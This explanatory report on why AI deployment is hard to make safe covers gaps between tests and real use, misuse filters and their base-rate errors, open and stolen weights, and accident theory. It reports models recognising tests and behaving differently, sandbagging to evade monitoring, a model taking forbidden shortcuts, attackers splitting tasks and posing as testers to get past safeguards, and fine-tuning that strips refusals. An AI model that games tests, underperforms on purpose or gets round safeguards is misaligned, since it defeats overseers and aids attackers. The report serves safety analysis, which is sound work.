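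Testing can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). With 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day.

### When real use differs from the tests

The rule of three assumes that tests and real use contain the same mix of tasks. They rarely do, and the difference is called distribution shift. Suppose one use in 10,000 is a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails on half of these. A million tests without a failure would suggest a rate of at most 3 failures per million uses, but the true rate would be 50 per million, or 5,000 failures a day at 100 million uses a day. Running more of the same tests would make the developer more confident without revealing these failures.

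Forecasts have the same problem. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that they are too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Even tests built from recent conversations go out of date, because people find new uses for a model, the news changes what they ask about, and other companies connect it to new tools. People also give a more capable model tasks that they never gave its predecessor.

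Attackers cause the most damaging kind of shift because they look for failures on purpose. By the rule of three, an attack that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000. An attacker who finds a wording that works can repeat it and publish it, so a request that was one in a billion during testing may be common a week later. Real attackers also adapt to the model's answers, which Jones and colleagues excluded from their misuse forecasts.

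A benchmark, a standard set of test questions, may also measure something other than what users need. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which researchers tuned models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while their scores on standard benchmarks held steady. A developer who checked only the benchmarks would have concluded that the warmer models were just as reliable. OpenAI's standard evaluations similarly missed the problem with the GPT-4o update.

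Another weakness of tests for dangerous abilities is that they measure only what the testers managed to get out of the model. Someone with a better prompt or better tools may get more. Li and colleagues found a small example when measuring how well models can spot a test. A fixed set of questions made some models look worse at this than they were, and they got better results by choosing questions for each model separately. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report raises the possibility that a model could do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

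### Models that recognise tests

These differences contribute to the evaluation gap, and a model that notices them can widen it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of traditional test records as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often crude, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

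Li and colleagues gave 12 models a harder version of this task, with conversations from many sources. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and telling them apart perfectly would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model scored highest. Chinese models seem to be following. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that they went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

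A model that can spot a test when asked may not act on that ability unprompted, and the evidence on whether models act differently is mixed. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used internal readings to link awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of audit conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema. As cheema complains, Anthropic did not report whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse than it would be in use, or by how much.

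A small experiment suggests that a model can behave better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when one added line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers only one environment.

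OpenAI, by contrast, found that models can behave worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study, published on 3 November, of whether six models respect warnings they come across while working. The researchers compared a safety test with roughly similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned being tested more often there (in the reasoning for 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases).

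Success apparently depended on how a model interpreted the test's purpose. Models that correctly identified the aim succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, while those that mistook it for a test of whether they would resist malicious instructions planted in their material succeeded in only 22.8%. This makes sense, because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a trick has a reason to ignore it. The matching between tests and real cases was only approximate, and six models are a small sample, but the result shows why developers can't simply assume that a model is somewhat worse than its test scores, since a test that the model recognises may exaggerate its faults instead of hiding them.

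Recognising a test may also make no difference to how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* cites a 2026 study which found that models' remarks about being tested have little effect on their behaviour. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. This was reasonable, because the evaluator could not know how, if at all, recognising the test had changed the model's behaviour.

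The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, and OpenAI has made progress on this. In the simulated conversations of Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified what it saw as a test 5.12% of the time, almost the same rate as in real use. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents because the tester has to imitate the files, websites and other programs that agents work with. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate these tools. When they gave it access to the original code and to records of earlier tool responses, a third model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

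Keeping tests realistic will take work. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The best material for realistic tests is also private, so outside evaluators have to use public conversations, which gave Williams and colleagues less accurate forecasts.

### Learning from a staged release

Developers can release a new model to 1% of users first, watch for trouble, and widen access if they find none. This supplies much of what tests lack, because the requests and their consequences are real. If the full product would have 100 million uses a day, 1% is a million, and three days without a failure would support a failure rate below one in a million. That figure would apply only to the first group, so the developer would have to choose people who resemble the rest of the users.

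The approach works well for failures that are fairly common, easy to notice and reversible. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update within days, and releasing it to fewer users at first and testing for flattery might have limited the damage further. For most everyday faults, such as wrong answers and broken code, monitoring and quick repairs are probably a better use of money than billions of tests.

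Releasing a model to a small share of users first can miss failures that are rare but severe. Suppose a model fails once in 100 million uses and would be used 100 million times a day after full release. Releasing it to 1% of users for ten days would produce 10 million uses, which gives the developer about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. After full release, the model would fail about once a day, and monitoring might catch the first failure. That is soon enough if the model has given someone the wrong train time, but too late if an agent has wiped a hospital's records or the model has given a capable group working instructions for a pathogen.

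Some harms also take a long time to appear. A person who gets help with a biological weapon may need months to make it, and the conversation may have looked like a student's, so a first stage of release with no reported harm would prove little. A model's good behavior while it is being watched also proves little. Anthropic's Risk Report, as Business Standard describes it, concedes that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe, which would weaken the company's confidence that they cannot exploit gaps in it. And if the developer has published the weights, it can't return to an earlier stage of release even if it discovers a problem.

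An agent can cause harm even before the first stage. The break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, happened during a test. According to Williams and colleagues, the most realistic tests let an unreleased agent act on live systems, but the agent could leak data or do damage during the test. A developer therefore needs containment and monitoring in place before testing begins, when it knows least about what the model will do.

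## Why harmful requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones

A question about how a lock works may come from a locksmith or a burglar, and the correct answer is the same for both. Such knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Whether a request counts as misuse depends on what the user means to do. The model receives only text, and a user with a harmful purpose can leave that purpose out or lie about it.

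Some people reveal a harmful purpose, and developers can train a model to refuse them. Other requests are ambiguous no matter how carefully anyone reads them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about the weaknesses of national plans for biological emergencies, whose answer could help a student, a defender or an attacker. Legitimate and harmful requests overlap even more in computer security, because programmers and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it.

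### Harmful projects made of innocent steps

A user can also divide a harmful project into steps that look harmless. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this a mosaic prompt and gives the example of ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. Its separate functions can be benign (backup software also encrypts files), and a filter that examines one conversation at a time can't detect a project spread across several. The user must know how to combine the pieces, so this helps a competent attacker more than a beginner.

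Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's Claude model to break into computer networks. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, a real job that involves the same tools. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

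The campaign lasted so long that it set off Anthropic's detection systems. Claude also hindered the operators by inventing results, including passwords that did not work.

Outsiders have had trouble checking this account. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticises Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, technical traces that other organisations can use to check whether the same group has attacked them. CyberScoop reported that experts were divided, and that Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said he could not disclose all the evidence pointing to China. These are good reasons to be cautious about who ran the campaign and how much Claude did, but they cast less doubt on the tactic of dividing up the work, which requires no unusual skill.

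Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports the same tactic in later cases. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons spread its work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes, apparently on behalf of Russian defence customers. Anthropic says this kind of activity is especially hard to identify because each request seems mundane. A hospital's purchasing office might send the same requests. All these cases come from one company and include only the misuse it caught, so they can't show how much it missed.

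### Why most flags are wrong

Malicious requests are probably a tiny share of the total, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter flags will be legitimate. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about 1% of the flagged requests would be malicious.

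| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,099 flags are right, or about 1 in 100. In general, if b is the share of requests that are malicious (the base rate), c the share of these that the filter catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

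bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

Catching every malicious request would barely change the share of flags that are correct, since it would add only one correct flag to the existing 99. Reducing false flags would help much more, but the false-flag rate f would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000 before half the flags were correct.

If a company had people review the 10,099 flags at two minutes each, the work would take about 340 hours, and a popular product may receive 10 million requests several times a day. The reviewers would also have to judge the same ambiguous text that the filter flagged.

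Even if a filter wrongly flags only 0.1% of requests, its errors are unlikely to fall evenly and will mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. If virologists sent one in every 1,000 requests, the filter could refuse all of theirs and still have a false-flag rate of about 0.1%, so a developer who looked only at the average would not notice.

The numbers are invented, and the real share of requests that are malicious varies by subject. If 1 in 1,000 requests about some specialised technique were malicious, half of the same filter's flags on that subject would be correct. Filters therefore work better on narrow topics where legitimate interest is rare than on subjects like computer security, where professionals routinely ask questions that sound risky.

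### The advantage of trying again

An attacker needs only one request to succeed and can try again after each failure. If each try has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time given ten attempts, although the success rate had been falling.

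The calculation assumes that failed tries have no consequences for the attacker, but an attacker who fails 299 times leaves a conspicuous record, and a company that tracks its users can act on it. Tries may also fail for the same reason, in which case 300 of them are much less likely to include a success than 300 independent ones.

### What no filter can guarantee

A better filter would reduce these errors, but several theorems show that no filter can eliminate them in every case. Glukhov and colleagues begin with programs, since models often write code. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as stealing passwords, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no filter can recognise all malicious programs without also blocking some harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem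 assumes unlimited memory and so does not strictly apply to real computers, but they note that detecting malware is difficult in practice too.

They also prove that a filter on a model's answers must block everything or nothing if it has to block harmful content in every possible code. The proof assumes that the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user requests, and that the filter sees the coded answer without knowing which codes the user can read. Any innocent text could then be a harmful text in code.

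This standard is so demanding that a filter would have to block a cake recipe because somebody might have a key that turns it into bomb instructions. The proof also assumes that the model follows coding instructions perfectly and that the filter has no access to those instructions. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the strict result does not cover a filter that checks both sides of the conversation, although such a filter would still face the problem of innocent steps.

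*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that check a user's prompt before the model sees it. Such a filter normally uses much less computation than the model, and the paper's proof exploits this difference with time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a certain amount of computation. If a puzzle takes a minute of computing to open and the filter can run for only a second on each prompt, the filter cannot find the message, but a model that runs for a minute can open the puzzle and follow the instruction inside.

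Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can reliably tell the two kinds of prompt apart. They assume that secure time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, and that the filter's designers can query the model but not look inside it. A related theorem shows that filters that check answers can also fail, even if they have more computing power than the model. This second result matters only where harm is hard to recognise from the answer, as in a long business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain clients.

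The theorem is limited because it shows only that some models have this problem. The model in the proof behaves in a contrived way, as Ball and colleagues admit, and the theorem does not imply that any commercial model resembles it. They reply that security flaws that once looked artificial have caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from users of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in 2016. Developers can also get around the theorem's assumptions by reading their own models' activations or using a filter as powerful as the model. Such a filter could double the cost of each answer, and developers would have to make sure that it was itself safe.

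These theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't measure how often a real filter fails. Antivirus software can't be perfect either, and it is still worth having. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat harmful requests as a computer security problem, where engineers expect some attacks to succeed and limit what each user can access.

### How much harm does a missed request do?

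The harm from a dangerous request that filters miss depends on how much the model's answer helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this in a physical laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, so the trial measured roughly what a beginner gains from models without filters.

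The models made no clear difference to the main result. Among participants with access to them, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The models seemed more useful for growing cells, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with them and 55.3% without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with models also got further through the steps of most tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows more clearly than text how to handle equipment.

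The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it appears from the headline figures. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, since models and people's skill at using them are both improving.

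Other evidence suggests larger effects. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models without safeguards were substantially more helpful than the internet alone on tasks chosen to stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Trained scientists may also gain more than beginners, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that its current models are more capable and need stricter safeguards. The trial is therefore good reason to doubt that chatbots gave beginners a virologist's skills in 2025, but it is weak evidence about what an expert could do with a model today.

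### How strict a filter should be

Developers can make a filter stricter by having it flag requests that look only slightly suspicious. Suppose this raises the share of malicious requests it catches from 99% to 99.9%, and the share of legitimate requests it flags from 0.1% to 1%. Among 10 million requests, the stricter filter would stop about one more malicious request and about 90,000 more legitimate ones.

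*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) calls this balance the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. If only 1 in 100 flagged requests is malicious, refusing them makes sense only if answering a malicious request does at least 100 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. Help with a crude scam email may not do that much harm, but help with a deadly pathogen easily could, even if the model contributed little. A company can therefore reasonably be stricter about biology than about most other subjects.

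Strict limits on biology requests still hinder legitimate work. WDBO, an American radio station, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had made its newest models more restrictive about biological research with possible uses in weapons. Some of that research presumably serves medicine. Bengio and colleagues note the same problem in computer security, where broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools and leave everyone less safe. Anthropic makes this argument for releasing models that can hack, and says its investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from the espionage campaign.

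### Looking beyond the single request

If a filter can't identify a request's purpose from its text, a company can combine several checks and collect evidence about the person asking. Shah and colleagues aim to make it "difficult or unappealing" for people to misuse dangerous capabilities, which is more realistic than trying to stop every attempt.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes one such arrangement. A classifier, a model trained to sort texts into categories, checks each request and blocks harmful ones. If the request passes, another classifier checks it together with the AI model's answer. The system records whatever it blocks and temporarily suspends users who repeatedly send suspicious requests. Before release, testers try to get around imitations of these safeguards, and the developer measures how many harmful requests the testers can get answered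 in a given time.

How much layered filters help depends on how the company combines them. If either of two filters can block a request, and each independently misses 1% of malicious requests, only 1 in 10,000 malicious requests gets past both, but the false-flag rate nearly doubles. If both must flag a request to block it, false flags become rarer and misses more common. However, the two filters may make the same errors. If one wrongly flags a vaccine researcher's question, the other probably will too. Each extra filter also uses computing power, and that expense matters more when competitors are cutting their prices.

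Monitoring whole accounts makes repeated attempts riskier for an attacker. Suppose a company suspends an account after five flags, and an attacker has a 1% chance of success per try and is flagged for each failure. The attacker then has about a 5% chance of success per account, and needs 60 accounts to reach a 95% chance. Without suspensions, one account would be enough. A typical customer who sends 1,000 requests would get one false flag on average, and only about 1 in 270 such customers would be suspended. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, using both automated safeguards and human investigators.

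This kind of monitoring requires the company to keep, and sometimes read, what its customers write, which is a serious intrusion when people confide in chatbots. It can also come too late, as in the espionage campaign, where the group had broken into several organisations before Anthropic banned its accounts. A company also sees only what happens on its own systems, so an attacker can divide a project among several companies' models as easily as among several conversations.

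Virologists and security testers would still draw far more flags than other customers. The most promising remedy for them is verified access, in which a company checks who someone is and where they work, then lets them use capabilities it withholds from the public. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still described such schemes for general models as hypothetical. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares them to the "know your customer" checks used in other industries, and notes that the company can revoke access if someone abuses it. Verification provides evidence of purpose that the text of a request lacks. It also makes the remaining flags more likely to be correct. If verified users had accounted for 90% of the false flags in the earlier example, moving them to a separate service would leave about 1,000 false flags alongside the 99 correct ones, so about 1 flag in 11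 would be correct instead of 1 in 100.

Such checks could have exposed the spies who posed as security testers, but they take time and favour people at well-known institutions. An independent researcher or a student in a poor country may have no credentials that a company recognises. Credentials are also better evidence of who someone is than of what they intend, and criminals can steal them. In one case that Anthropic describes, attackers stole a customer's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. All of these measures depend on the company running the model itself, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without the filters.

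## Why released or stolen models cannot be recalled

The open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B has about 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill a 140-gigabyte file, which fits on a memory stick and takes about three hours to download over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection. A copy works exactly as well as the original. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying one costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own or rented computers without telling the developer.

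### What a developer gives up

OpenAI was able to start withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on the company's own servers. If it had published the weights, it could have offered a corrected version but could not have made anybody switch. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who has kept a copy can keep using it or post it elsewhere. Products other companies have built on the model also keep its flaws until those companies update them.

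The developer also cannot filter or record what people do with a private copy, or block them by suspending their accounts. An attacker can therefore keep trying to misuse the copy with nobody watching, and can study it for weaknesses that similar closed models share.

A copied model keeps the refusals it learned in post-training, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples they choose. This takes little training because post-training mostly changes how a model behaves and leaves in place what it learned in pre-training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing protections within several hundred training steps, each of which slightly adjusts the weights. The paper's own attacks on a small model ran for up to 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would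 cost less than $140 if each chip rents for $4 an hour.

Attackers may not even need to retrain the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the hacking skills of recent open models, and the models' safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after the testers asked again a few times. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, allowed it to help develop attacks on software.

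### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gains the same freedom, probably with a more capable model. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind. That is only mildly reassuring, because copying leaves the original file in place, so a company may not notice the theft, and it may keep quiet if it does.

In a 2025 report on its security, Anthropic describes measures such as requiring two people to authorise sensitive actions and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. The speed limit works because model weights take up so much space. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes. At a gigabyte per second, a thief could copy it out in about half an hour, but at a megabyte per second it would take 23 days, and the company might well notice before then. A thief who first compressed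 the weights to a quarter of their size would still need almost six days.

Anthropic designed these measures to stop attackers other than governments. State intelligence services are harder to keep out, and Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Companies could make some improvements quickly, but securing the hardware supply would probably take years. RAND, an American research organisation, argues that if AI advances rapidly, adequate security will require heavy investment starting immediately. Anthropic lists theft among the areas where it needs to improve its preparedness "quickly and dramatically". Some other developers have made no public commitments on security.

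### How soon an open model catches up

A closed model's abilities can become widely available even if nobody steals its weights, because other developers build similar models and publish them. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into an index of capability. In May 2026, it found that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. These scores are imprecise, and the uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6, from 148 to 159, is wider than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models.

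AISI estimates that the lag in hacking is four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks lacked active defenders.

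It is unclear whether open models are catching up. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, and its later tests found a shorter one. But Epoch AI put the lag in general capability at three months in October 2025, and its later estimate was slightly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking as of October 2026.

All of these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open ones. Open models could take longer than that to catch up with today's closed ones if the leading models have recently made a large jump. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. According to The Decoder, AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model, and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the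 leading American models.

Open developers may owe part of their speed to distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. This works on closed models because it doesn't require access to their weights. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* notes that outsiders don't know how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. It also reports leaked remarks in which DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and could get only 16,000. If Chinese companies remain short of chips, their models may fall further behind the leading ones. Developers can also stop publishing their weights. Alibaba, which has published many models, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through a programming interface.

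The price of a given ability also falls. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. An attacker with $1,000 could pay for 80 attempts with the older model or about 3,600 with the newer one. The drop is sometimes smaller. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These figures are based on advertised prices and easy tasks, so they may not hold for difficult attacks. An attacker who runs a model at home doesn't need a supplier at all, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of leading models within a year.

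### What safeguards on the leading model achieve

Suppose a company releases a closed model in January that can find a new class of software flaws, and nobody can get past its safeguards. If another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model in June, attackers have the same ability from then on, whatever the first company does to its own product. The safeguards have delayed misuse by five months. AISI calls such a delay "preparation time" because defenders with access to the closed model can use those months to find and repair flaws first.

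The value of the delay depends on what defenders can do with it. Five months is enough to repair a lot of software but probably too short to prepare hospitals for a new pathogen. Repairs can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. But if no developer publishes a comparable model, the safeguards on a closed one may keep most people from using a dangerous ability for years.

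### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer that wants to publish its weights can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They first searched the training documents for a list of terms such as "pathogen". In the stricter version, they removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which made up 8.4% of the pre-training documents. In the other version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored some of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

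The researchers then asked the models biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one, and no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated subjects were not noticeably lower.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on scientific texts about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the protections added after pre-training could withstand. One of those protections, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no such effect on the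 filtered models.

A filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge that someone gives it. Filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The researchers point out that a person who can look up the passage may not need much help from the model. That is true of simple facts, but a model might also explain the passage or combine it with others.

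Ten thousand steps is also a modest obstacle in absolute terms, as the researchers acknowledge, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run more. They think good training texts may be harder to get than computing power. Their research materials, including the test questions, cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material may take more expertise to assemble. Nobody has measured how much such material an attacker would need.

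The results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, so they are weak evidence of whether a large model could guide someone through laboratory work. The method also seems to work better for removing facts than for changing behaviour. In other experiments, filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models resistant to producing it. The method may be hardest to apply to computer security, because a developer could hardly remove the knowledge an attacker needs without ruining the model's ability to write and repair software.

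### The case for publishing weights

Publishing the weights lets people outside the company study a model thoroughly. Jose and Stastny could retrain Llama-3.3-70B and watch its behaviour change because Meta had published it, and AISI says that some of its safety research requires access to weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, and speakers of a less common language can adapt a model that its developer didn't design for them. Customers also benefit from the fact that published weights can't be recalled, because the supplier can't change or withdraw a model they depend on.

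Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, cannot change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. One successful defence does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models, and neither argument includes a count of attacks prevented or made possible.

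Openness also limits the power of the few companies that can afford to train a leading model, because others can build on their work without permission. Critics reply that hostile governments and criminals can do the same. But keeping weights private does not remove the danger from governments. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, says its main concern is authoritarian states having powerful AI, whether or not those states publish their models. Its second concern is the misuse of AI for cyber or biological attacks.

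### Marginal risk

Supporters of openness often argue that the danger of a release should be judged only by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. The comparison is fair, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already on the internet. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that publishing similar models in 2025 would have added little to what beginners could do with the internet alone, although the trial was too small to rule out a large effect.

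Small marginal risks can add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If a government allows any release that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by no more than 5% of its current level, then after 20 such releases the chance could be 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times what it was, even though every release met the limit. A release's marginal risk also depends on what other companies do. If two companies are about to publish equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no risk, since the other's model will be available anyway.

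A company that is unsure of the marginal risk can delay publishing a model's weights, but it can't recall them once they are published. It therefore has good reason to test more before releasing weights than before opening a hosted service, even though people lose the benefits of the model in the meantime. The tests should include versions that the developer has deliberately retrained for harmful use, because attackers will do the same. OpenAI tested such versions of gpt-oss, the open models it published in August 2025, and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. That result covers only the retraining methods OpenAI tried, and anyone who later develops better ones can apply them to the released weights.

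## How wide deployment turns single faults into large accidents

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but by then a fault may have reached millions of people. How far the fault spreads depends largely on how the systems around the model are connected. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such connections after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and researchers have since applied it to AI.

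### Normal accidents

Perrow argued that two properties together make a system prone to large accidents. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means a fault passes from one part to the next before anyone can step in. A row of dominoes is tightly coupled but simple, so anyone can see what will happen and leave a gap to stop it. A city's streets are complex but loosely coupled, because a driver who meets a closed road can wait or turn off. A nuclear reactor has both properties, so when something goes wrong, its operators may not understand it in time to stop it.

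*Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and bring down the system. Perrow thinks that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident. Fukushima's operator, for example, admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. The theory therefore implies only that care is sometimes not enough, not that most disasters are unavoidable.

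Each backup or alarm added to make a system safer is another part that can fail or interfere with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. People may also take more risks when they have backups.

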